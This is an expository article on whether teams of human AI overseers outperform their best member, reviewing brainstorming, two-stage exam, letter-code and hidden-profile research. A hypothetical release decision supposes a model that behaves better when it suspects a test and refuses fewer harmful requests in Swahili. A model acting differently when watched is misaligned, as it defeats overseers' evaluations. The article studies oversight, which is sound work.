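# Do teams of human overseers outperform their best member?

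## What it means for a team to beat its best member

Human overseers of AI check what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. Much of this work happens in teams. A laboratory that wants people to check a new model's answers can assign the job to its best reviewer or to a team of five that includes that reviewer. The team takes roughly five times the working hours. It has more knowledge and more people looking for errors, but it also has to agree on a judgement, and the four weaker reviewers can talk the best one out of a correct view.

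Psychologists have run versions of this comparison since at least 1940, mostly with students or paid volunteers who solved puzzles, estimated quantities or listed ideas. Experiments with people who oversee AI are much rarer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise AI software agents, describes most existing work as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks. Most conclusions about teams of overseers therefore rest on evidence from other kinds of work, and how well that evidence applies depends on the overseers' task.

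### Four oversight jobs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. They expect overseers to divide the work. An operator may watch single outputs, a domain expert may take the borderline cases, and developers may study the system's behaviour over weeks. A team of operators combines its members' efforts quite differently from a team of developers, so it helps to separate four jobs when comparing teams with their best members.

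Judging an answer means deciding whether a single output is correct, safe or fit for use. A team of judges has to give one verdict, so a member who judges correctly helps only if the others come to agree. Monitoring a process means watching a system run and raising the alarm when it goes wrong. One alarm is usually enough, so a second watcher helps by catching faults the first one misses, provided that neither becomes less attentive because the other is there.

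Investigating a model takes longer. Auditors try to work out how a model behaves and why, for instance whether its training has left it with a goal that its developers did not intend. They gather clues over time, and different people may hold different ones. A red team is a group of people who look for ways to make a system fail before others find them. Their results can be added together, so if one tester finds six failures and another finds five, the team has eleven, minus any duplicates.

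Researchers have studied judging the most. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes reviewing outputs as the key to overseeing any AI system, and it is also the easiest of the four jobs to test in a scored experiment.

### Three baselines

Whether a team is "better" depends on what it is compared with. In a 1982 review of experiments on groups and individuals, Hill separated four comparisons. A group can be compared with an individual, with the most competent individual in a set of people, with the pooled responses of that set, or with a mathematical model of what the group ought to achieve. Later research mostly uses three baselines, which are the average member, the best member and the nominal group.

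Suppose five reviewers separately judge 100 answers, and the laboratory already knows which answers are correct. The reviewers get 90, 80, 75, 70 and 65 right. They then discuss another 100 equally difficult answers and get 84 right as a team. The team's score is eight points above the members' average of 76 but six points below the best member's 90.

A nominal group has as many people as the team, but they work separately and a researcher combines their output afterwards. For yes-or-no judgements, the simplest method is a majority vote. If the five reviewers' mistakes were independent, a vote would get about 91 of the 100 answers right, slightly more than the best reviewer's 90 and clearly more than the team. Real reviewers tend to misjudge the same hard answers, so a real vote would probably do less well. The laboratory could truthfully report that its team beat the average reviewer by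 eight points, but it would have done better to take a vote without a meeting or to have the best reviewer judge all the answers alone.

For tasks that produce lists, the researcher pools the lists and removes duplicates. The method goes back to a 1958 experiment by Taylor, Berry and Block, described in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987). The advertising writer Alex Osborn had claimed that the average person could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor and his colleagues had people brainstorm for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four, then merged the solitary workers' lists in sets of four to form "nominal groups". These produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups. Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 experiments that Diehl and Stroebe collected. The other four experiments, all with groups of two, found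 no difference.

Professionals showed the same pattern. In *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, from 1963, 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at one company brainstormed some problems alone and equivalent ones in teams of four. In 23 of the 24 teams, the members came up with more different ideas when they worked separately, and the quality did not suffer. Results on quality are more mixed in other studies. Nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up the quality ratings of every idea, but that total mostly tracks the number of ideas, and Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent pattern on other measures of quality. Quality matters to a red team because finding one severe failure can be worth more than finding thirty trivial ones.

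Researchers compare real groups with "nominal groups", made up of people who worked alone, in two different ways. Brainstorming researchers pool everything that the separate workers produced. *The Task Space*, a large experiment on groups and individuals, instead compares the real group with the best person in the nominal group or with a random one. A real group can therefore beat the best individual but still fall short of the pooled total. In one of the experiment's tasks, people thought up ways to sort food into categories, and interacting groups produced on average 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. To beat the pooled total of separate workers who all performed at that individual's level, a group of three would have needed more than three times as many ideas as that individual, and a group of six more than six times as many.

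At least one law prescribes something close to a nominal group. Under the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets it out, an organisation that uses certain AI systems to identify people from biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't require the checkers to discuss the match. The Act allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives December 2, 2027 as the starting date. If each of two checkers wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches and wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 true ones, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will wrongly confirm only 4 of every 100 false matches but wrongly reject 36 of every 100 true ones. Whether the pair beats one checker therefore depends on which mistake does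 more harm.

### Synergy and process loss

The psychologist James Larson, in a 2010 book on small groups, distinguished two sizes of gain. As *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* explains Larson's terms, synergy is an objective gain in performance that comes from the interaction between members. A team shows weak synergy when it does better than its average member, and strong synergy when it does better than its best member. Researchers usually get both figures by subtraction. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, people ranked a set of items alone and in groups, and the researchers scored every ranking by its distance from an expert ranking. They subtracted the members' mean score from the group's score to get weak synergy, and the best member's score to get strong synergy. The five reviewers above would come out at plus eight and minus six. (*The Task Space* uses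 ratios instead of differences, and the words "weak" and "strong group advantage".)

Research on people who work with an AI also uses the standard of strong synergy. Gaube and colleagues treat synergy as the most demanding form of effective oversight, reached when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone. Such synergy seems to be uncommon. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of a human and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is a reason not to assume that a pair will do as well as its better member, though it doesn't establish how a team of five humans would perform.

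The standard terms for explaining why a team might fall short of its best member come from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who wrote in 1972 that a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus its process losses. Potential productivity depends on what the task demands and on what the members know and can do. Process losses are the productivity lost when members coordinate badly, try less hard, or argue until time runs out.

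The size of the process loss depends on how the team's potential is defined. If whichever reviewer is right can always convince the others, the team of five will fail only on answers that all five misjudge, about one in two thousand if their mistakes are independent. Its potential is then almost 100, and a score of 84 means a process loss of about 16. This assumption holds only where a correct answer is easy to prove to colleagues, a property that psychologists call demonstrability. If the team can realistically do no better than a majority vote, its potential is 91 and the loss is seven. A team can also have a process loss and still show strong synergy. With a score of 93, it would beat its best member by three points but still fall about seven short of a potential of almost 100.

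Brainstorming experiments show most clearly where the losses come from. Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations: people might hold back for fear of criticism, let others do the work (social loafing), or lose ideas while they wait to speak. In one experiment, they asked 48 German schoolboys to brainstorm alone or in fours. They told some that the researchers would assess each person's output, and others that only the pooled output would count. The boys produced more when they expected personal assessment, but groups still lagged far behind boys working separately, so loafing could not be the main explanation. A later experiment manipulated the waiting directly, and it accounted for most of the loss. Schoolboys discussing a topic for a quarter of an hour are very different from a red team with a week to break a model. But people in any meeting have to speak one at a time, which suggests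 that testers should search on their own before they compare notes.

### The best member, in hindsight and beforehand

"The best member" can mean the person with the highest score once the results are in, or the person a manager would have picked before the work began. These are often different people, and a manager can give the job only to the second.

If three reviewers who are each truly 80% accurate judge 20 answers, each will get 16 right on average, but luck will spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 1.8 answers (the square root of 20 × 0.8 × 0.2). If their luck is independent, the highest of the three scores will average about 17.5 out of 20, or 87%, and half the time it will be 18 or more. The top scorer's true accuracy is still 80%, so that reviewer will average 16 on the next 20 answers.

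A team with a true accuracy of 82% would be better than each of its three members, but on 20 answers it would average 16.4 correct, about one fewer than the top individual score. This happens because the "best member" is chosen for having the highest of three scores, which tends to select for good luck, while the team has only one score.

The size of this distortion depends on the test. With five equally able reviewers, the top score averages about 18 out of 20 (90%). With three reviewers and 200 answers, it drops to about 82%, close to their real ability. Short tests and large teams therefore make strong synergy look rarer than it is. The distortion is smaller when reviewers make mistakes on the same answers, because their scores are then closer together. Beating the hindsight bar by a clear margin over many trials is hard, and a team that falls short may still have been the right choice.

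In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes a forecasting experiment in which Janet Sniezek compared several ways of reaching a group forecast with a simple average of the individual forecasts. Groups that reached a consensus through discussion cut the error by 0.8%. Groups that discussed the question and then chose one member to decide for them cut it by 7.5%, more than any other group method. The best members cut it by 11.6%. If those members were identified from the results, as is usual, the difference between 7.5% and 11.6% is roughly how much accuracy the groups lost by not knowing in advance whom to trust.

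Past accuracy is a limited guide to who will be most accurate next. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, give the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of a panel of roughly 50 forecasters in the second half of 2005. Sohn's forecasts for the first half of 2006 ranked 34th on growth and 32nd on inflation. When people have no track records to go on, they often mistake confidence or talkativeness for expertise. Mannes and colleagues tentatively summarize the research as showing that people can pick out the better members of a group but not the best one. In *Helping Groups Determine Their Most Accurate Member* (1996), groups that learned the true answers during practice became better at naming their most accurate member, although the same person was seldom the most accurate from one item to the next. But these groups did not match that member's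 accuracy any more often, apparently because they did not consistently use what they had learned.

Mellers (2015) provides good evidence on the other side. It describes forecasting tournaments whose organisers moved each year's top performers into elite teams of "superforecasters". Their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, when it should have fallen back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. Their own skill does not explain all of this, because by then they were highly motivated and working in strong teams. The number of questions probably explains much of the contrast with Sohn, who came top over a single half-year. A laboratory can name its best reviewer with some confidence after scoring its reviewers on several hundred answers, but after 20 it is close to guessing.

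Whether a team beats its best member can depend on how the best member is identified. Mannes and colleagues write that the average judgement of three to six well-chosen people beats the best member "with near certainty". Their best member is the person with the best record so far, and they compare the average with that person's next estimate. This is the comparison a manager needs, and it draws on some 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and about 28,000 economic forecasts. But that person is easier to beat than the member who proves most accurate in hindsight. The people whose estimates were averaged had also made them independently, so the result supports consulting several people but does not show that they should discuss the question together.

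### What "reliably" demands

An average gain can come from a few teams. If nine of ten teams score one answer below their best member and the tenth scores 15 above, the mean difference is a gain of 0.6 answers, but a laboratory that sets up one such team has a nine in ten chance of doing worse than it would have with its best reviewer. A team can also beat its best member narrowly on most days and fail badly on an important one. To support the claim that teams reliably beat their best member, a report therefore needs to give the share of teams that do so as well as the mean difference.

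Testing whether teams beat their best member also requires more than one task. A team that does well at word puzzles may do poorly at moral dilemmas. In *The Task Space*, groups beat the average individual in almost every condition, but beat the best individual in only a minority of them. Most of the literature consists of single experiments with a single task, which cannot show this variation.

Whether a team beats its best member can depend on how performance is measured, even within one task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) had groups and individuals assign students to rooms under constraints, such as that two particular students may not share. On complex versions of the task, the groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but on simple versions they were not. According to a University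 of Pennsylvania summary of the study, *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform...*, the quality of the groups' solutions fell as the problems grew more complex, and their efficiency rose only because their speed more than made up for it. Overseers who watch a live system might accept worse answers in return for speed, since a late alarm can be useless, but auditors who have two weeks to decide whether a model is safe to release gain very little from reaching a worse answer sooner.

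## Student teams and letter-code problems: the strongest evidence for teams

Some of the best results for teams come from ordinary university courses. In 1989, Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported on students who took multiple-choice or true/false course tests alone and then immediately retook them as teams. Both scores counted towards the course grade, so the students had a reason to try hard each time. According to Wikipedia's *Assembly bonus effect*, 215 of the 222 teams (97%) had a higher total score than their best member.

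Michaelsen's *Getting Started with Team Learning* describes how a course of this kind works. The teacher forms teams of five to seven people with varied backgrounds and keeps them together for the whole term. Each of the four to seven units begins with a test of 18 to 20 questions on the reading. Students hand in their own answers, then discuss the same questions in their teams, where every member has to state and defend a choice. Each team agrees on its answers and gets its score immediately. Michaelsen thinks keeping teams together matters because people in new groups avoid disagreement and rely on their most competent member, while people in established teams are willing to challenge each other.

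The teams were held to a high standard, because the "best member" was whoever turned out to have the highest total, and a top score over about 100 questions owes much less to luck than one over 20. But the design favours the teams in two ways. First, they see every question a second time, and a good student who retook the test alone might gain a few marks too. Second, adding up scores across tests helps them. Suppose Ana gets 18 out of 20 on the first test and 14 on the second, Ben gets 14 and then 18, and their team gets 17 both times. The team does worse than its best member on each test, but its total of 34 beats the 32 that Ana and Ben each have.

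A count of winning teams also doesn't show how much they won by, and the counts in other classes have been far less one-sided. Vermont State University's *two stage exams* summarises a 2018 study of master's students by Levy and colleagues. Discussion clearly helped the average student, who scored about one standard deviation higher in a group than alone, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to its top sixth. But only about half of the groups beat their top student, and the other half did worse.

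### Ten questions and two students

Michaelsen, Watson and Black argued that their teams had shown an "assembly bonus effect", a term that Barry Collins and Harold Guetzkow introduced in 1964. To show this effect, a group has to do better than any of its members and better than any combination of what the members can do separately. The second requirement is much harder to meet.

If A knows the answers to questions 1 to 7 on a ten-question test and B knows the answers to questions 4 to 10, each scores 7 alone, leaving aside lucky guesses. If they work as a team and use every answer that either knows, they score 10. The team beats its best member by three points, although nobody has produced a new answer. To show an assembly bonus, the pair would have to correctly answer a question that neither could answer alone.

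Scott Tindale and James Larson, who later distinguished weak from strong synergy, raised this objection in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (1992), and the original researchers replied in the same journal. The critics compared teams with a decision rule that psychologists call "truth wins", under which a team answers a question correctly whenever at least one member had it right alone. For A and B, the rule predicts a score of 10. If they scored 9, they would beat their best member by two points but fall one point short of what they jointly knew.

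Tindale and Larson ran computer simulations based on the 1989 results and added some of their own data from a similar setting. According to Wikipedia, the teams never did as well as truth wins predicts when the results were analyzed question by question. Tindale and Larson concluded that Michaelsen's teams were very unlikely to have shown an assembly bonus and had done about as well as groups in standard laboratory experiments. Michaelsen and his colleagues replied that the simulation was wrong, that the new data were too limited to rely on, and that Tindale and Larson had overstated how well laboratory groups do. Tindale and Larson then restated their position.

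Later work supports the critics on single questions and Michaelsen on total scores. Stasson and Bradshaw (1995), in *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences*, found that groups beat their best member on total score but often fell short of that standard on single questions. They attributed the higher total scores partly to "synergistic" effects and partly to complementary knowledge, with members making up for each other's weak spots as A and B do.

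Whatever the explanation, 215 teams outscored their best members, and someone who only wants the higher score has no reason to care whether a team created its answers or collected them from its members. But the explanation matters for predicting when a team will help. If B knew only the answers to questions 1 to 5, A would already know them all, and the team would still score 7. Five reviewers with the same training and the same blind spots are in nearly the same position. And if a laboratory already knows that A is reliable on the first seven questions and B on the last three, it can divide the test between them and get 10 without having them work together.

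Pooling also requires the members to work out who knows the answer and who is guessing. A and B agree on questions 4 to 7 and disagree on the other six. If they settled every disagreement by tossing a coin, they would get three of the six right on average and score 7, no better than either gets alone. If they picked the right answer five times out of six, they would score 9.

Some teams do seem to find answers that no member brought. *Collaborative exams* (Jang, Lasry and colleagues, 2017) studied two-stage exams with open-ended questions, which are harder to get right by luck than multiple-choice ones. Half of the teams that began without a correct answer still reached one together, and even the strongest members gave more correct answers after collaborating. This is evidence against the view that teams only share answers their members already have. But the team round was again a second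 attempt, which weakens the evidence. A computer also scored that round automatically, so if the teams saw their results as they went along, some may simply have tried again.

### Cracking a letter code

A laboratory problem avoids some of these difficulties because nobody knows the answer at the start. Patrick Laughlin, Erin Hatch, Jonathan Silver and Lee Boh used one in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). The participants were 760 University of Illinois students, according to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, and they worked alone or in groups of two to five.

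The experimenter secretly matches the letters A to J with the digits 0 to 9 at random. On each trial, the solvers propose a sum in letters, such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters. They then propose a hypothesis, such as A = 1, and hear whether it is true. The solvers try to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

Suppose G is 8 and J is 6. The solvers, who don't know this, ask for G + J and get the reply FH, which stands for 14. Two different digits can't add up to more than 17, so F must be 1. Longer sums can reveal more. The digits from 0 to 9 always add up to 45, so if the solvers ask for the sum of all ten letters and get the reply HE, they know that H is 4 and E is 5. Most people would not think of this trick, but anyone who does can explain it in a sentence, and the others can check it by adding up the digits.

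Laughlin and his colleagues compared each size of group with the best of the same number of people working alone, so a group of four was compared with the fastest of four separate solvers. Groups of three, four and five all beat the best individual and proposed more complex equations. The three sizes did not differ from one another. Pairs needed more trials than the larger groups and did no better than the faster of two people working alone. The larger groups therefore showed strong synergy, measured against the individual who turned out to be best. Their advantage can't have come from pooling ready-made answers, although members may have pooled skills and tricks.

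Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found the same pattern as the much larger experiment, though with only ten groups of three. They tested 90 students in Chicago, who worked alone, in 15 pairs or in the groups of three. The groups of three needed 6.7 trials on average, against 8.5 for the best of three individuals. The pairs averaged 8.87 trials, the same as the best of two individuals.

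It is less clear why a third person makes such a difference. Wiley and Jensen looked for signs that members were checking each other's proposals. One sign of poor checking is a redundant equation, such as asking for F − B after learning that A + B = F. About 60% of the individuals and 53% of the pairs asked for at least one, but only 20% of the groups of three did, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups of three also chose more informative equations. Wiley and Jensen suggest that a third member creates a majority and a minority, so people have to defend their views with evidence. In an earlier study, Wiley had seen pairs of students passively accept each other's statements.

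The groups of three also seemed better at using one member's skill. Groups of three with a single member who could solve an algebra problem outperformed individuals, while pairs with one such member did not. But the comparison included only four groups of three and nine pairs, and Wiley and Jensen say the exact mechanism is still under investigation. Laughlin's explanation, quoted in ScienceBlog's *groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*, is that members of larger groups generate and adopt correct responses, reject wrong ones and process information effectively. This doesn't explain why two people can't do the same.

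Three reviewers seem more efficient than five on problems of this type. The Psychologist reports that Laughlin's team drew this conclusion but wanted to see whether it held for other problems. The experimenters counted trials rather than minutes, and a group that debates each equation may use far more working time per trial than a person alone. They also gave truthful feedback at every step, so a group that had agreed on a wrong answer soon found out. People who oversee AI often get no such feedback, or get it only after the system is in use.

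### Demonstrability

Letter codes suit teams because a good idea is easy to prove. Laughlin and Ellis worked out in 1986 what makes an answer demonstrable in this sense. They listed four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts within which it can solve the problem, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem themselves know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
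4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

A question about the area of a circle with a radius of 5 meets all of these conditions in a group that knows some algebra. One person who remembers the formula can write it down, put in the number and get 78.5, and the others can follow each step, so "truth wins" is a reasonable prediction. If any of the conditions fails, a member who is right may need support from other members.

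A team can use less of its members' knowledge when a correct answer needs more support. In the earlier example with five reviewers, the team's potential was almost 100 if one correct member was enough, about 99 if two were needed, and 91 if a majority was needed.

In many problems, people can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them can rule out "odd numbers". But "even numbers" and "rising numbers" both fit, and only more data can settle which is right. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, gave rule-finding problems to groups of four and to sets of four separate individuals. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding hypotheses that the evidence had already ruled out, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. Groups can apparently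 use their members' knowledge more fully to reject wrong answers than to recognise correct ones.

The conditions also depend on the people in the team. Nate Meikle, a business researcher at the University of Kansas, points out in Niccum (2022), *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, that team members may want to please their boss more than they want the right answer. A junior reviewer with a sound proof may not push it, and senior colleagues may not look at it closely. Meikle and his co-authors developed a questionnaire for teams to rate themselves on the four conditions. They wrote 42 statements, had about 200 people judge how well each one matched a condition, and kept the best 12. About 200 other people used these to rate a team they had worked in. The questionnaire could show a laboratory which conditions its reviewers think are missing,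 but a high self-rating does not prove that a team will beat its best member.

Meikle's example of a good demonstration comes from the investigation of the 1986 Challenger disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, one of 14 people on the investigating team, brought a piece of the rubbery material from the space shuttle's booster seals to a meeting. After he squeezed it in a clamp and put it in ice water, it didn't spring back. The others didn't need Feynman's knowledge of physics to see that a seal made of this material could fail in the cold.

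### Which oversight judgements a reviewer can prove

A failing unit test closely resembles the circle problem. A unit test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the output against the expected one. If one reviewer says that an AI agent's code mishandles empty files and has written a test that fails, colleagues can run the test in seconds. They have to agree that the code should handle empty files, but they don't need to have suspected the fault or to trust the reviewer. The same is true of a mathematical proof that software can verify, and of a red team's prompt that reliably gets dangerous instructions out of a model. On judgements like these, one good reviewer can be enough for the team to reach the right answer, and adding people with different knowledge should help.

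But it is much easier to demonstrate that code has a bug than that it is safe to use. A failing test proves that there is a fault, but passing a test doesn't rule out other faults. Even when proof-checking software confirms that a proof establishes a theorem, reviewers still have to judge whether the theorem covers the property they care about. A member who is right should therefore convince the team more often when they have found a problem than when they believe there is none.

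Some faults can be proved in principle, but not in the time available. A security specialist may see that three harmless-looking changes by an AI agent together open a way into a system, but might need two days to build a working attack that proves it. If the meeting lasts an hour and nobody else knows enough security to follow the reasoning, the other members have little to go on except the specialist's reputation. Separate experiments on pairs of unequal ability address how well people recognise the better judge in that situation.

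Deciding whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones is harder still. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a loan application because of low income, but one reviewer suspects that the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode. The explanation would look equally plausible either way. The reviewers may disagree about what counts as a model's "real" reason, and the text in front of them doesn't contain enough information to settle the matter. A reviewer who is right therefore can't prove it to the others, and can easily lose the argument to someone more confident or more senior.

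The reviewer can test the suspicion, much as Feynman did. The team can resubmit the application with only the postcode changed. If the recommendation reliably flips, everyone can see that the stated reason was incomplete. If it stays the same, the team has ruled out one hidden influence in one case but still can't tell whether the explanation is true.

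## Hidden-profile experiments: teams that hold the answer and miss it

Psychologists call a task a hidden profile when no member of the team is right at the start and the team can find the correct answer only by combining facts that different members hold. In most experiments, the majority of teams get the answer wrong, even though such tasks ought to suit teams very well.

### A small hidden profile

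Suppose Carla, Dev and Erin have to decide whether their lab should release a model. All three know that the model refused almost every harmful request in the standard tests and that outside testers found no serious failures. Each also knows something the others don't. Carla has noticed that the model behaves better when a prompt hints that it is a test. Dev has found that it refuses far fewer harmful requests in Swahili than in English. Erin has heard that a large customer plans to switch off the filter that catches dangerous answers. For simplicity, assume that all five facts matter equally.

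| | Facts for release | Facts against release | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 2 | 1 | Release |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | Release |
| Erin | 2 | 1 | Release |
| All three together | 2 | 3 | Don't release |

All three reviewers see the same two facts for release, and each also sees a different fact against it, so the panel as a whole has two facts for release and three against. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes the same structure in a criminal case, where three people share two pieces of incriminating evidence and each also knows one piece pointing to innocence that the others don't.

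If this panel voted without meeting, release would win three to none, because all three reviewers rely on the same two facts and so make the same mistake. A discussion could correct it, but only if the reviewers share what each of them alone knows and then change their minds.

### Groups with all the facts and groups with scattered facts

Hidden-profile research began when Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked psychology students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C each had four good and four bad, and the remaining facts were neutral.

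In 18 groups, every member read everything. In another 38, each member read about all four of A's bad points but only two of A's eight good ones. The members had different pairs, so together they knew all eight. The researchers warned everyone that other members might have information they lacked. They collected the descriptions before the discussion, so the students had to work from memory.

When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose A, compared with 18% when the information was scattered among members. Before the discussion, 67% of the fully informed students privately preferred A, so their groups did better than their average member. About 23% of the students with scattered information preferred A, and discussion did not improve on that. Only seven of their groups chose A, and each happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

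Many later experiments have found the same difficulty. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing...* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) summarises a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information. The size of this gap depends on whether "eight times" refers to rates or to odds. If 80% of fully informed groups succeed, the success rate for hidden-profile groups would be 10% if the figure refers to rates, or 33% if it refers to odds (a drop from 4:1 to 1:2).

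Success also varies widely between tasks. In an experiment by Sharika and colleagues, 23 of 44 groups solved a hidden profile about hiring a professor. It is therefore safer to conclude only that groups are much less likely to succeed when the facts are scattered among their members, without expecting a particular failure rate.

### Why discussion often fails

A fact that everybody knows has more chances of coming up. If n people know a fact and each mentions it with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them mentions it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is 0.4 for Carla, Dev and Erin. The chance that someone mentions a given shared fact is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, but the chance that Dev mentions the Swahili result is 40%. On average, the discussion will include about 1.6 of the two facts for release and 1.2 of the three facts against.

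Carla would have to hear from both Dev and Erin to count more facts against release than for it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Adding reviewers who know only the shared facts makes the imbalance worse. With six people on the panel, a shared fact has a 95% chance of coming up, while Dev's result still has a 40% chance.

Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave groups of three a choice between two professors, one of whom had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts they all knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, also had groups of three choose a professor. Each member knew two facts about the best candidate that the others lacked, and groups working without help mentioned an average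 of 1.7 of these six facts.

Groups can also settle a question by comparing preferences, with little attention to the facts. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members in favour of one candidate and the fourth in favour of another. The majority's candidate won in 24 of them. Where two members agreed and the other two each preferred someone else, the pair's candidate won in 13 of 16 groups. Most of these groups chose the candidate who would have won a vote before the discussion. In an extreme case from a later experiment, the members of one group stated their preferences, saw that they agreed and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

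Even a team that shares all its facts may miss the best answer, because people discount information that contradicts what they already think. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (2003), Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested people individually, so nobody could interrupt them, outvote them or withhold a fact. Participants first received one member's share of the facts in a hiring decision, then read the record of a discussion in which the members had exchanged all their facts. Most participants whose initial facts were misleading still missed the best candidate.

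Repetition may add to the problem. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* suggests that people fail to correct for hearing the same argument several times. If all three reviewers bring up the same good test results, the panel may treat that one fact as three reasons to release the model.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate a failure to mention facts from a failure to use them. In the experiment, 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each favourable fact about a city counted as one point and each unfavourable fact as minus one. On all the facts together, Eldoron scored six and Myloria two, but each member's own share of the facts put Myloria first. Some groups had no help, while others got a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or a facilitator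 run by OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Neither type of facilitator knew anything about the cities.

The AI facilitator got people to share more. Its groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and 61% of them heard something new from every member, compared with 39% of groups without help. But only 23% chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the groups without help, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 21% of those with a reminder. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

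The researchers worked out what each group would have chosen by adding up the facts its members mentioned. Eldoron would have won in 60% of the groups without help and 63% of those with the AI facilitator. Many groups had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city but chose another. Some of this gap may reflect differences over which facts matter, since the scoring counts a city's weather as much as its transport. But facts about Myloria were also more closely tied to the groups' choices than facts about Eldoron, as we would expect if people stuck to their first preference.

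### Remedies

Groups decide better when their members disagree before the discussion. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose one of four pilots for an airline. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The participants studied their own facts and privately named a favourite, and the researchers used these preferences to form the groups.

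When all three members preferred the same wrong pilot, only 7% of the groups chose the right one. That rose to 26% when the members disagreed but all preferred wrong pilots, and to 62% when one member already preferred the right pilot. All 19 groups with full information chose correctly. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

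Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement in 1985, but they had tried to create it by varying the facts that people read, and members' actual preferences did not closely match the plan. The later experiment is a better test because it formed groups based on preferences that people had already stated.

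A laboratory could copy part of this method by asking reviewers for their private views and adding someone who disagrees if they all agree. It can't deliberately add a supporter of the right answer, because it doesn't yet know what that is. The rise from 7% to 26% is therefore a better guide than the 62% to what disagreement alone can do.

A devil's advocate, someone asked to argue against the group, is easier to arrange. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the facts mislead members more strongly.

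*Listen First, Comment Later*, a strategy+business summary of a 2010 paper by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports that groups made better choices when members introduced new information at the start and held back their opinions until the end. *Effects of consensus information and task demonstrability on preference-consistent information evaluation*, by Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports that making the right answer easier to prove reduced members' bias, but only when they didn't know what the others preferred. A panel that opens with a show of hands may therefore lose some of the benefit of good evidence.

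This advice seems to conflict with the benefits of disagreement, since members who keep their opinions to themselves can't find out that they disagree. Perhaps the damage comes from learning that everyone already agrees. If so, a chair could collect opinions privately, check whether they differ, and start the meeting with the facts.

In the most encouraging recent result, Córdova and colleagues had 138 groups of three choose a professor in an online chat, either without help or with OpenAI's GPT-5 as facilitator. The model followed the conversation and chose when to summarize, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. In some groups it wrote to everyone, and in others it messaged each member privately. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. Groups without help agreed on the right candidate 33% of the time, compared with 57% for groups with either form of facilitation.

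This result does not necessarily contradict Alsobay and colleagues, because the two tasks distributed facts differently. In the city task, every member began with facts that favoured the same wrong option. In the professor task, one member's facts favoured the right candidate, and the other two members' facts each favoured a different wrong one. The groups in the professor task therefore began with the kind of disagreement that had helped in the pilot experiment, and usually with a supporter of the right answer.

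The facilitators differed too. The city task's facilitator wrote to the group every 90 seconds and mainly collected information, without challenging an early consensus. In the professor task, the instructions for the shared facilitator also listed the subjects on which each member had private information, such as teaching or funding, so it could ask the right person. The experiments don't show which of these differences mattered most.

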